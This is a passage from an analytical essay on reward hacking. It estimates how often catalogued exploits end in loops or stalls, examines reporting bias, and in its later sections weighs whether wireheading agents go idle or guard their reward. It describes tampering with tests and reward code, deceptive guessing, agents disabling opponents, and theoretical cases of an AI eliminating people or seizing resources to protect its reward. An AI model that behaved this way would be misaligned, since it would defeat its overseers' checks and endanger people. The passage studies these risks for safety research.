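The effect of training may be more lasting. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made one model from the other by using reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The trained model exploited the settings more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% in non-coding settings and 301% in coding settings. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the original models sometimes struggled to get far enough in a complicated task to exploit it.

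More reasoning at test time had a weaker effect. Every model exploited the settings more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of the six models. Gaming became less common, but didn't stop, when models had an explicit way to give up or were told not to use a particular exploit.

These rates cannot be converted into a share of loops. But they are based on a known number of trials, which the catalogues lack, and a future test could use the same method with tasks that let a model either finish or keep collecting reward.

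### Categories with no place for a loop

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined parts of 11 public datasets into 92,761 rows for testing whether language models can recognise reward hacking. Their six categories describe what kind of behaviour an exploit is and what it targets:

- output style gaming, such as padding a text to make it longer;
- sycophancy, or agreeing with the user to win approval;
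- evaluation gaming, such as storing the expected answers to a test instead of solving the problem;
- environment exploitation, such as changing a time limit so that a slow program passes;
- reward tampering, such as rewriting the program that checks an answer;
- deception, such as inventing plausible guesses after reading the solution to a word puzzle.

Five of these appear in the benchmark's free-form responses, while sycophancy appears only in its multiple-choice questions. A loop or a stall could fall under several of them. GenProg's empty list would be evaluation gaming, because it passed an automatic check without solving the problem. A model that padded its answer for a higher score would be labelled as gaming output style whether it added one unnecessary paragraph or never stopped.

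Interventions are easier to identify in this scheme, but only roughly. The main evaluation used 5,021 responses, including honest ones for comparison. Of these, 334 are reward tampering and 43 are environment exploitation, together 8%. Another 1,976 are evaluation gaming, which mixes interventions such as altering a test with shortcuts such as storing its answers. Counting all of those as interventions would raise the share to 47%. The range is too wide to compare with the 16% in the older catalogue. The category sizes also depend on which datasets were available, and researchers deliberately prompted the hacking in some of the data.

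The scheme also separates interventions that look alike. Altering a test counts as evaluation gaming, altering the program that runs the tests counts as environment exploitation, and altering the program that computes the reward counts as reward tampering.

Sorting such cases automatically would introduce its own errors. The four strongest models that Quan and colleagues tested on all the data recognised reward tampering with at least 98% accuracy. They were 54% to 72% accurate on environment exploitation, though these figures are only indicative because there were at most 43 examples. The same models were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets in which an AI system used tools over several turns than on the other sources.

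Runs of that kind would give a language-model agent time to fall into a loop. The evaluation left out any transcript longer than 32,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). This limit makes the test cheaper and easier to run, but it removes the longest runs, where a loop would be easiest to recognise.

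## How do selection and reporting distort the share?

Quan and colleagues state which transcripts they left out of their test, but nobody recorded which cases failed to reach the master list. Before an exploit can enter the list, a researcher has to notice it, recognise it as an exploit and describe it somewhere. Then someone has to submit it, Krakovna has to admit it, and later edits have to leave it in place. The true share of loops and stalls is higher than the 18% in the strict count if they get through these steps less often than other exploits do, and lower if they get through more often.

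### The reporting ratio

The reporting ratio, k, is the likelihood that a loop or stall enters the catalogue, divided by the same likelihood for any other exploit. Suppose p is the true share of loops and stalls among all exploits. The catalogue then contains loops and stalls in proportion to p·k and other exploits in proportion to 1 − p, so its share is

s = p·k / (p·k + 1 − p).

Rearranging this gives the true share:

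p = s / (s + k(1 − s)).

If k is 0.5, for instance, each listed loop or stall represents two cases and every other entry represents one. The 11 clear cases then count as 22, alongside 51 other exploits, which makes their share 22 out of 73, or 30%.

| Reporting ratio | True share from the strict count (11 of 62) | True share from the broad count (23 of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 23% |
| 1 | 18% | 37% |
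| 0.5 | 30% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 86% |

If clear loops and stalls made up half of all exploits, k would be about 0.22, meaning that other exploits would be four to five times as likely to reach the list.

k is the product of the ratios for each step. Six steps with a ratio of 0.8 each give a k of 0.26 and imply a true share of 45%. Six steps at 1.25 give a k of 3.8 and imply a true share of 5%. Slight preferences can therefore distort the share badly if they all favor the same kind of example.

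The next table gives the likely direction of each effect and how well the evidence supports it.

| Source of distortion | Effect on the share of loops and stalls | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing odd scores | Raises it for loops, lowers it for stalls | Conjecture |
| Mistaking stalls for failed training | Lowers it | Conjecture |
| Leaving surprises unpublished | Unknown | Documented loss |
| Fixing exploits early | Could go either way | Conjecture |
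| Submitting amusing cases | Probably raises it | Documented appeal, conjectured direction |
| Copying from Lehman and colleagues | Lowers it | Documented, but for only 21 exploits |
| Rejecting suboptimal solutions | Lowers it | Documented rule, conjectured effect |
| Giving similar loops a single row | Lowers it | Documented for one study |
| Shortening descriptions | Lowers the strict count | Documented practice, conjectured effect |
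| Including many Atari games | Raises it | Documented |
| Including much artificial evolution | Lowers it | Documented |
| Leaving out staged tests (newer collection only) | Raises it | Documented rule, conjectured effect |

### What researchers notice

Researchers often notice an exploit because of a strange score. Lehman and colleagues recount that Robert Feldt expected his aircraft-braking problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator. Another researcher, breeding creatures to jump, saw some scores improve almost tenfold. He had to watch the creatures to discover that they were somersaulting without jumping.

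An ordinary score gives people no reason to look for an exploit. A loop that keeps adding points can produce an extraordinary score, as the second Q\*bert exploit did, whereas a stall such as the Tetris pause only protects the score the agent already has. This would make loops easier to notice than stalls. Loops are also easy to spot on a screen, while researchers needed closer analysis to find that the networks sorting food from poison were ignoring their inputs.

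Some loops score poorly. The Elevator Action agent that kept killing the first enemy never reached a good score, so it could be mistaken for an agent that had learned badly. The list doesn't record how anyone discovered an exploit, so we can only guess how the likelihood of noticing one affects the share.

### Stalls that look like failures

An agent that does nothing may have found an exploit, but a failed training run can look the same. A researcher who sees an idle agent might sensibly change the settings and start again. Nobody appears to have counted how often stalling exploits go unrecorded for this reason.

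The nearest evidence comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tests language models as agents that run commands and edit files. It gave each run 15 minutes and marked it as failed if it ran out of time or crashed. The benchmark also has a category for attempts to disrupt the grading, such as triggering a timeout or exhausting the memory. These attempts earn no credit, but the software logs them as exploits. An agent that sat idle until its time ran out could therefore be recorded as an ordinary failure or as an attempted exploit, depending on what the log showed.

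Thaman's benchmark is weak evidence about the master list. Idling earned nothing in it, so it was not a stall in the sense used here, unlike GenProg's empty list. The benchmark only illustrates how easily a test can classify inactivity as failure.

Automatic detectors could find loops more readily than stalls. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, include repetitive behaviour among the signs of specification gaming. Another of their detectors learns which sequences of three actions are normal and flags runs that depart from them. This detector might classify a single repeated idle action as normal, since many games involve stretches of waiting. Shihab and colleagues did not test whether their detectors find loops more readily than stalls.

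### Surprises that nobody publishes

Lehman and colleagues say researchers usually treat a surprise as an obstacle. They fix the bug, refocus the experiment and perhaps reduce the episode to a single data point. Most of these stories never appear in print, partly because the exploit prevented the experiment from answering its question. Researchers instead tell them as jokes in their groups or as light relief in conference talks. Surprise is also subjective, which makes it awkward to report in a scientific paper. Dharna and colleagues say that people in machine learning generally also seldom document such behaviour formally.

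Both groups are in a good position to know, because they looked for unpublished stories and found plenty. Neither estimates what fraction goes unreported or says whether loops go unreported more often than other exploits. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable a result was once they know it, so a researcher might leave out an exploit that now seems obvious. Pausing a game to avoid losing may seem more obvious than evolving a radio, but this is conjecture.

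If the submissions that Lehman and colleagues turned down survive, a coder could check whether loops and stalls are more common among them than among the accepted ones. This would measure the organisers' taste, but it would not account for stories that people never sent.

### Exploits that end early because someone fixes them

Researchers have little reason to let an exploit continue. When William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon, the algorithm put all the atoms at one point in space. The physicists changed their model to forbid this, but the next search produced a result that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. In the game NERO, robots learned to wiggle up walls, and the developers fixed the fault that let them do so.

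Fixing an exploit early can hide how it would have ended. Shihab and colleagues found that reward hacking usually emerged between episodes 200 and 800 of training, developing gradually in 67% of cases, suddenly in 24% and intermittently in 9%. They recommend intervening during that middle period. This is good practice, but it may remove a behaviour before it has settled. An exploit that was about to become a loop would then be listed as a shortcut, lowering the share of loops.

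The opposite error is also possible, where the list records a loop as the agent's final behavior but more training would have led it to something larger. No catalogue follows enough exploits after discovery to show which error is more common.

### The appeal of a good story

Krakovna attributed the list's wide use to its being fun, standardised, up to date, comprehensive and collaborative. She noted that people enjoy reading about AI systems that cheat in unexpected ways, and that many had posted their favourite examples on Twitter. This attention seems to have prompted further submissions. According to a comment under her announcement, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, recent interest had brought in a number of new ones.

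It is less clear which exploits people enjoy most. *How AI Agents Cheat*, a blog post about the spreadsheet, picks out six:

- the networks that alternated between food and poison;
- the simulated species that ate its young;
- the Road Runner agent that killed itself;
- an image classifier that took a ruler in a photograph as a sign of skin cancer;
- the Tetris pause;
- CycleGAN's hidden messages.

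One of the six cases is a clear stall (17%), and the broad count adds two borderline loops, for a total of three (50%). The corresponding shares in the master list are 18% and 37%. Six cases chosen by one blogger can't establish a preference for stalls or loops.

Loops work better on video than stalls, because a few seconds of a boat going in circles are enough to show the exploit. A stall leaves little to see, although the Tetris pause makes a good one-line story. If contributors prefer exploits that make good clips, the list has too many loops and the true share is lower than 18%.

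Krakovna's purpose may have the opposite effect. She has said that people shown a single example tend to reply that the designer could just close the loophole, and that this reply is harder to defend against 50 examples. Another agent circling for points would add less to her argument than a new exploit would, so a compiler might be less inclined to look for more looping examples.

### What was lost between one paper and the list

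Lehman and colleagues' paper makes it possible to calculate a reporting ratio for one step. The master list includes two of the paper's four clear loops and stalls, and 14 of its 17 other exploits. The ratio is therefore

(2/4) / (14/17) ≈ 0.61.

If the same ratio applied to the whole list, the true share would be about 26%. Both missing cases are stalls, but the list also omits some memorable shortcuts. In one, an evolved lens system performed twice as well as two designs described as probably optimal in an earlier study, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

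Four cases are far too few for a firm estimate. If the list had included one more of the stalls, the ratio would have been 0.91. The ratio also covers only what happened after publication, and ratios at earlier steps could reinforce or cancel it.

### Deciding what gets a row

Krakovna's rule against merely suboptimal solutions is more likely to exclude loops and stalls than many other shortcuts. An agent that keeps collecting a small reward can look like one that failed to learn the game, whereas a program that earns a perfect score by overflowing a simulator is hard to mistake for a poor learner.

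The rule doesn't necessarily distort the share. If the question is how often exploits, as Krakovna defines them, end in loops or stalls, then the catalogue should leave out behaviour that is merely suboptimal. A problem arises if she rejects a genuine exploit because it resembles poor play, or if a reader applies the 18% to everything that goes wrong when agents pursue reward. There is no public record of rejected submissions, so nobody can check how often she rejects genuine exploits for this reason.

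Similar loops can also share a row or be left out of the list. For example, the list includes only one of Toromanoff and colleagues' five Atari loops. Other exploits sometimes share rows too, so combining cases doesn't always reduce the number of loops.

When the list had about 50 entries, Krakovna estimated that she had spent around ten hours creating and maintaining it, or about 12 minutes per entry. That is enough time to assess a description but not to read many papers closely. She has also said that she clarifies or shortens some summaries. Shortening could remove the detail of how an exploit ended. The Road Runner entry lacks this detail, although nothing shows that her editing removed it.

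Entries also occasionally disappear. The blog post quotes the spreadsheet's entry on a skin-cancer classifier, but the 62-entry copy doesn't include it. Restoring it and classifying it as a shortcut would lower the clear share only from 17.7% to 17.5%.

### The mix of experiments

The list contains many examples from artificial evolution, partly because it draws on Lehman and colleagues' paper. It also contains many from Atari games, which researchers commonly use to compare learning methods. Clear loops are much more common in the Atari entries, so the share depends on the mix of entries.

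If Atari games made up half of the list, and the shares within and outside Atari stayed the same, clear loops and stalls would account for 29% of entries. Nobody has defined the population of experiments that the list should represent, so no particular mix is the right one.

Atari may account for so many of the examples partly because agents exploit it more often. Among the episodes that experts labelled for Shihab and colleagues, reward hacking occurred in 28.7% of those from Atari and 16.2% of those with simulated robots. A catalogue of every exploit from equal amounts of training in both settings would still contain more from Atari.

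Dharna and colleagues apply a different filter in *AI Finds A Way*. With one exception, the CAPTCHA case, they exclude staged demonstrations, in which researchers set up a situation to find out whether a model will manipulate or threaten someone. For example, they left out a model that traded on inside information in a simulated company and then tried to cover it up. They wanted surprises from research with some other aim.

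Leaving out staged tests is reasonable, because whoever stages a test also decides much of what the model can do in it. But most staged tests are designed to detect deception or coercion, which would count as shortcuts or interventions, so leaving them out probably raises the share of loops. Adding ten staged cases with no loops would reduce the clear share in that collection from three in 17 (18%) to three in 27 (11%).

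The newer collection also invites further anecdotes through a public repository, so future additions to it, like those to the master list, will depend on who chooses to submit them.

### Why the confidence interval is too narrow

Researchers usually express uncertainty about a share with a confidence interval. For 11 cases out of 62, the Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 29%. If researchers repeatedly drew 62 exploits at random and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

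The interval accounts only for random sampling error, but these 62 entries are not a random sample. It would shrink if the list grew, even if every new entry were selected and reported in the same way. The entries are also less independent than the method assumes, since several come from the same program or paper.

Uneven reporting widens the range considerably. If the reporting ratio k is between 0.5 and 2, the true share could be as low as 5% (applying 2 to the bottom of the interval) or as high as 45% (applying 0.5 to the top). This range depends on the limits assumed for k.

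Aviation safety has dealt with the same problem for decades. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others in the United States can report incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the national aviation regulator, the FAA. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and people who report within ten days receive limited immunity from enforcement. The FAA warns that many events still go unreported because people don't know about the system, lack the motivation or consider an incident too minor. It concludes that the reports "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends", but can be very effective for identifying hazards.

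The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains why voluntary reports can't yield valid safety measures: they are a nonprobability sample, meaning that nobody knows how likely each event was to be included. The council contrasts them with data from flight recorders, which can cover every flight by a suitably equipped aircraft. But recorders don't show what a pilot intended, and many small aircraft don't carry them.

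The master list includes only examples that people chose to report, like voluntary incident reports in aviation. It doesn't log every training run, so it omits the uneventful ones.

### Studies that count every run

Several recent studies have a known number of trials, but they sort exploits by method or cause, so they don't show what share of the exploits are loops or stalls.

Shihab and colleagues studied the settings closest to those in the master list. They collected 15,247 episodes from 15 environments, including five Atari games and four simulated robots, using five learning algorithms. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3%, or about 460. For the rest, Shihab and colleagues relied on agreement between at least three of their six detectors. They acknowledge that this is circular and treat the results as exploratory.

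Shihab and colleagues divided the hacking into six categories and recorded its severity and how it emerged during training, but none of these measures shows how an exploit ended. Their specification gaming category, which covers 39.8% of the hacking that the experts identified, has the circling boat and the Tetris pause as its two examples. It therefore groups loops and stalls with every other shortcut that met the reward's literal terms. The agents' saved states and actions might still show how the exploits ended, but somebody would have to review the roughly 460 episodes and code each ending.

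The result would still depend on how the researchers chose their environments and episodes. They built three of the 15 environments to provoke particular kinds of hacking. They ran each configuration ten times, which would make 750 runs of only about 20 episodes each if they tried every algorithm in every environment. Yet hacking usually emerged after episode 200. They may have kept a sample of episodes from longer runs, in which case the 21.3% depends partly on which episodes they sampled.

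Thaman's benchmark has more detailed logs. The thirteen language models tested, all since superseded, exploited between 0% and 13.9% of the tasks. Thaman sorted the exploits by method into six categories, none of them for repetition. The most common was sequence manipulation (31%), such as inventing an intermediate result instead of doing the work to produce it. Reading answers from files that were not part of the task made up another 24%. Most exploits in these two categories would be shortcuts, while most in the tampering category would be interventions.

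Thaman's manual check of the benchmark would be worth copying. It covered 50 runs that the software had flagged as exploits and 50 that it had not. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. The catalogues can't be checked for missed exploits in this way, because the unremarkable runs were not kept.

*Terminal Wrench* (2026) describes a much larger search, in which researchers told agents to look for ways to pass a task's automatic check without solving it as intended. More than 40,000 trials on 1,860 tasks yielded 331 tasks with confirmed exploits. The final dataset keeps 3,632 exploits, along with the failures and honest solutions from the second stage of testing. The most common category is "hollow implementation", with 2,243 exploits (62%).

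The name suggests code that passes the check without doing the work. Some of this code could resemble GenProg's empty list and count as a stall, and some could return invented results and count as a shortcut. The share of stalls could therefore be very large or quite small, and we can't tell which from the published categories. Either way, the share would describe agents that researchers had told to cheat.

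*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compares how often models won games with and without using exploits planted in them. Reading a planted solution consistently helped, but models sometimes triggered a logical bug without turning it into a win. A count of endings would therefore need to treat runs with an exploit that earned nothing separately.

### How to measure the share

A better study would choose its environments before anyone knew which exploits they contained. It could draw them at random from published collections, so that nobody picked a game because it was known to produce loops. Some environments should offer rewards that reappear, some should let the agent do nothing, and some should contain an object or program that the agent could alter. If an environment allowed only one of these, its design would largely determine how the agent ended up behaving.

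The researchers would keep every run, including those that crashed, timed out or seemed to have learned nothing, and would leave exploits unfixed until each run ended. Each environment would need several time limits, because short runs can hide larger exploits. Length can also affect how many exploits occur. In Thaman's benchmark, exploits became much more common once a chain reached five tasks, the first point at which agents had to produce something they could not check.

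*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, lists what a credible report of reward hacking should state, including the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, the rule for what counts as an exploit, whether agents could inspect the tests or scoring code, and whether the behaviour persists after researchers close the loophole. The survey advises against combining different mechanisms into one rate, so the study should report loops and stalls separately as well as together.

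Two coders would then classify the endings without seeing each other's decisions or knowing which result would support which side of the dispute over idle agents. They would also code a random sample of runs in which no software had detected an exploit. Their raw agreement could be misleading, because if each coder independently marked 18% of exploits as loops or stalls, they would agree about 70% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieve. With 95% raw agreement, kappa would be about 0.83, close to the 0.847 that the experts in Shihab and colleagues' study reached when labelling hacking.

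The study would need about 225 independent exploits to estimate a share near 18% to within five percentage points. That would take around 1,100 runs if one run in five produced an exploit, or 4,500 if one in 20 did.

But exploits from the same environment are not independent. Ten boats trained in the same race might all find the same lagoon. Suppose each environment produced ten exploits, and the correlation between their endings was 0.5. The number of exploits needed would then rise by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, to more than 1,200 from over 120 environments. Adding environments would therefore help more than repeating runs.

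The analysis plan should be written before the first run. A National Academies committee that reviewed NASA's aviation survey found no evidence that the survey team had documented such a plan or analysed early data to catch problems. Because of this and other deficiencies, it advised against using the public data to calculate rates.

The researchers could also use the full set of exploits to estimate part of the reporting ratio. They could show the exploits to people who had never seen them and ask these people which ones they would submit to the master list. If they chose 20% of the loops and stalls and 40% of the other exploits, the ratio for the submission step would be 0.5.

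## Does the share show what a wireheading agent would do?

Even if a study found that exactly 18% of exploits end in a loop or a stall, we would still not know whether an agent that controls its own reward goes idle or keeps acting. That depends on what the agent could gain by acting further, and hardly any of the catalogued agents controlled their reward.

### Why it might stop

The self-limiting view is the claim that an agent which has wireheaded would go idle and so pose little danger. *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a forum post, starts from a familiar story in which a superintelligent AI turns the world into paperclips because each paperclip raises its reward. The post's author asks why the AI wouldn't simply raise the number itself, and expects that it would soon "brick" itself, ignoring commands and doing nothing else. The argument has four steps:

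1. The agent gains control of its reward.
2. It sets the reward to the maximum.
3. No further action can improve on the maximum.
4. The agent therefore stops.

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach similarly tweeted that no superintelligent AI would bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function". *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a forum post that describes the tweet as tongue-in-cheek but tries to state its argument charitably, suggests easy hacks such as bribing a person to change the AI's source code. Any of these would be faster and less risky than converting the solar system into something else.

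Speed and risk are good reasons for a reward-maximising agent to take control of its reward early, but not to stop afterwards. A commenter under the post asks whether the argument assumes a lazy AI. The question is fair, because a reward-maximising agent has reason to save effort only if effort reduces its reward.

### Why it might keep acting

The reply accepts that the agent gains control, but treats reward as something that has to keep arriving:

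1. The agent gains control of its reward.
2. It receives the maximum only while its control lasts.
3. Its control could always end, for instance if people switched it off or repaired the reward.
4. Some actions make this less likely, such as guarding the equipment or acquiring resources to protect it.
5. An agent that plans ahead therefore keeps acting.

The two arguments disagree about whether the agent maximises its present reward or its total future reward. Suppose the maximum is 1 per step, the agent has a probability h of losing control after each step, and g is the discount factor. The expected total is

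1 + g(1 − h) + g²(1 − h)² + … = 1 / (1 − g(1 − h)).

| Chance of losing control at each step | Expected total with g = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 91 |
| 0.01% | 99 |
| 0 | 100 |

An idle agent that faces a 1% risk gets half of what it could get with perfect security. An agent that counts only the current step gets 1 whatever the risk, so it has no reason to guard anything.

The gains from extra security also shrink quickly. The first tenfold cut in risk adds 41 to the total, the next adds 8, and removing the remaining risk adds only 1. If the reward stays at the maximum whatever the agent does, even a gain of 1 is worth pursuing. But if seizing resources might provoke people into shutting the agent down, the agent could do better by not seizing them.

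*Why just make an agent which cares only about binary rewards* states that an agent whose reward is either zero or one benefits from taking over the reward function only if doing so raises the probability of getting a one. People could therefore discourage a takeover by making it dangerous and making the alternative safe.

Some recent proposals try to create those conditions. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider giving an AI what it wants if this takes few resources and the AI hasn't been caught behaving dangerously. In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Redwood Research tentatively proposes steering any reward hacking towards a harmless kind of reward-seeking that developers could satisfy. Under both proposals, developers have to design a contented reward-seeker, which would arise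 by default if the self-limiting view were right.

In a stronger version of the self-limiting view, an agent that can rewrite its own code could change how it predicts the future as well as its reward, so that it always expects to be safe. But it would have to judge that change using its existing predictions, and it would predict that a false belief in its own safety wouldn't make the reward last longer. The agent might still make the change by accident, so this doesn't rule out an agent that disables itself.

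Developers would probably switch such an agent off anyway, because an AI that ignores commands is useless, and build another whose reward was harder to reach. Even if most wireheading agents went idle, those still in use would be the ones that hadn't.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) worked through both situations using idealised agents based on AIXI. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected value. No real computer could run it, but it helps show what a perfect planner would do.

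Their delusion box represents any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own observations. Everything the environment sends to the agent passes through the box first, and the agent chooses the program that the box runs. A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.

Using the box can be the better choice even if the agent isn't certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r the average reward without using it. Using the box is worth more than P per step. Not using it is worth less than P·r + (1 − P), even if the agent would receive the maximum reward in every environment without a box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds if r is 0.5.

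Ring and Orseau also considered agents that seek a goal, correct predictions or knowledge. The goal-seeking agent uses the box because it can show the goal as already achieved, and the prediction-seeking agent uses it because it can supply a sequence that is easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on it, since it can't learn about the world from observations it has written itself.

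Up to this point nothing can harm the agents, and Ring and Orseau note that the agents have nothing to lose by using the box. The self-limiting view holds in this setting because a reinforcement learning agent that has permanently programmed the box has nothing more to gain.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's code. They compared the reinforcement learning agent with a survival agent, whose only objective is to keep its code unchanged. In their simplest case, the environment can replace the agent only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show zero. The original agent receives a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, so in practice both agents have the same objective and the same best behaviour.

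This is the strongest theoretical support for the reply, but Ring and Orseau argue from a special case and do not claim a general proof. An agent also does not always need to seize resources to survive. They show that in some environments a survival agent will stop exploring because it comes to expect that a particular action would delete its code. An agent that avoids every risky action might look idle. They suggest that the goal-seeking agent might reach safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

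The word "wireheading" comes from experiments in which rats could stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. According to AISafety.info, some pressed a button until they died of hunger or thirst. These rats stayed active but failed to protect the body their reward depended on. A planning agent would have stopped to eat. Ring and Orseau similarly write that their reinforcement learning agent, unlike a human drug user, keeps its ability to reason and to receive information from the world.

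The first step in both arguments, that the agent takes control of its reward, can also fail. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) describes agents that choose not to deceive themselves because their goals refer to a model of the world rather than a reward signal. Hibbard compares this with his own decision not to take methamphetamine because he predicts the drug would harm things he cares about now. *Superintelligence and wireheading* warns that one component of such an agent could still wirehead. A component that chooses actions according to another component's ratings might manipulate the source of those ratings and then protect it.

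### Corrupt rewards with no threat

Everitt and colleagues help explain why an agent would pursue a false reward, but not what it would do next. They proved that no agent can be sure of doing well if any reward might be corrupt in any way. In that case, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest possible, where regret is how far the agent's true reward falls short of what it could have earned if it had known its environment.

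The simplifying assumptions help surprisingly little. Even an agent that tries to maximise true reward can end up in a corrupt state, because it can't tell which high rewards are genuine. The agent can always stay put in this setting, so it has no threat to guard against and loses nothing by standing still.

Everitt and colleagues also list the boat race under misspecified reward, separately from wireheading. It is therefore a poor illustration of the self-limiting view, even though the boat's behaviour looks similar.

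### A fortress around a camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne give the most alarming version of the reply in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). In an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, researchers behind the paper explain it with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. An agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as reward.

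All the agent's past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent can find out which one determines its reward by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, so the agent concentrates on what the camera sees. It shows the camera a 1 and tries to keep the 1 in view forever. Extra energy can always reduce the risk of damage from people, asteroids or cosmic rays, so the agent competes with humanity for all the energy on Earth.

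The argument depends on six assumptions, each of which could fail.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | It may never consider where its reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Its design may make it too cautious to experiment |
| It has no strong initial bias against the idea that the signal itself is the goal | If it has only ever seen chess, winning at chess may be a much simpler explanation of its reward |
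| It can test that idea cheaply | If it plans only a short way ahead, even a brief test may cost too much |
| Given a wide enough choice of actions, it can probably do whatever no theoretical argument rules out | People may physically confine it |
| It can beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible | Nobody may ever build an agent that capable |

The most fundamental objection is that a trained agent need not value reward at all. Reward changes an agent's policy during training, but the trained agent may pursue whatever usually came before the reward. A commenter under *The Lebowski Theorem* imagines an AI trained on chess that fills the universe with tiny chess pieces. AISafety.info lists supporters of shard theory, an account of how training forms an agent's goals, among those who consider wireheading unlikely.

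Some tasks require an agent to work out where reward comes from. For example, an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a long series of unfamiliar video games can't do well unless it uses the reward to discover what counts as success in each one. This is a good reason to expect agents to seek reward deliberately in such tasks, but a weaker reason to expect every advanced agent to do so.

The objection weakens the self-limiting view as much as it weakens the reply. If an agent's real goal is chess pieces, getting the maximum reward gives it no reason to stop. It also has no reason to protect the reward as an end in itself, although it might take control of the reward to prevent further training from changing its goal.

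The claim about energy is also less certain than the rest of the argument. Any extra security is worth having if the agent can get it without losing reward or creating new danger. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that might eliminate anyone who could remove a photograph from its camera. The agent might have reason to do this if there were no risk, but doing nothing might be safer if people could fight back.

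### What the catalogued cases add

None of the 11 clear loops and stalls involves control of the reward signal. This follows from the coding rules, which count any exploit that changes the score record as an intervention. Relaxing the rules would make little difference, because only two of the 62 entries clearly involve tampering with the reward.

These two cases support different conclusions. After GenProg's program deleted the correct answers, it output nothing, as one might expect on the self-limiting view. Eurisko's rule kept claiming credit for the most valuable concepts. But neither was planning ahead, since GenProg's program was a product of selection and Eurisko's rule followed a fixed procedure.

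The agents that looped mostly could do little else. The boat's controls moved it around a race course, and nothing in the game represented a person switching off the computer. Supporters of the self-limiting view would expect such an agent to circle for points, and so would supporters of the reply, because the agent had no control over its reward and no way to protect it.

Evidence favours one view over another only if it is more likely under that view. If looping is equally likely under both, even a hundred examples of looping boats wouldn't favour either. That holds whether the true share of loops and stalls is 18% or 90%, so correcting for biased reporting wouldn't help.

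Two cases are more relevant to the dispute, since the end of a game is the nearest equivalent to a shutdown in most of these settings. PlayFun's pause in Tetris looks like idleness, but it also kept the game from ending, as the replacement lives did in the Q\*bert loop. Either exploit could illustrate an agent that settles for what it has or one that protects its source of reward. Neither agent needed either motive, since a search for high scores would find both exploits.

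The interventions show that an exploit can reach beyond the intended task. The tic-tac-toe player, for instance, disabled the programs that might have beaten it. This makes the reply a little more plausible, because it shows that removing an obstacle can be the easiest way to score. But those opponents threatened only the player's chance of winning a match, so the case doesn't show an agent protecting a reward signal it already controls.

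### An observation that would separate the views

A useful test needs an agent with a long horizon, a reward channel it can control, a visible threat to that channel and a way to remove the threat. If any of these is missing, both views may predict the same behaviour.

In a hypothetical example, a simulated robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it holds a lever. A technician will arrive after 20 steps and permanently disconnect the lever. The robot can keep the technician out by closing a door, but closing it takes five steps, during which the robot earns nothing.

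| Length of run | Hold the lever throughout | Close the door first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 20 | 15 |
| 25 steps | 20 | 20 |
| 100 steps | 20 | 95 |

Without discounting, closing the door is worthwhile only in runs of more than 25 steps. In a 20-step run, both views predict that the robot will hold the lever throughout. In a 100-step run, the self-limiting view predicts the same, while the reply predicts that the robot will close the door. The researchers should also run the test without the technician, in case the robot closes doors for some other reason.

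If the technician appeared throughout training, an ordinary learning algorithm would probably teach the robot to close the door, because doing so gets more reward. This would show that the training worked, but not what a wireheading agent does when it meets a new threat. The experiment would be more informative if the robot learned about levers, doors and technicians separately and first encountered them together in the test.

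A robot might leave the door open because it is content with its present reward or because it failed to understand the danger. To find out which, the researchers could test whether it closes a door to protect an ordinary source of reward, such as points for sorting parts. If it protects the points but not the lever, that would be good evidence for the self-limiting view.

Closing one door is much less extreme than seizing the world's energy. To test for escalation, the researchers could offer the robot more barriers, each of which removes part of the remaining risk, and record where it stops. They should also track anything the robot builds or starts, because a commenter under *The Lebowski Theorem* suggests that an AI could build a second AI to protect its reward and then sit still itself.

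### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave language models direct control of their reward. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. There were three conditions:

- In Control, the reward was an external score for the answer.
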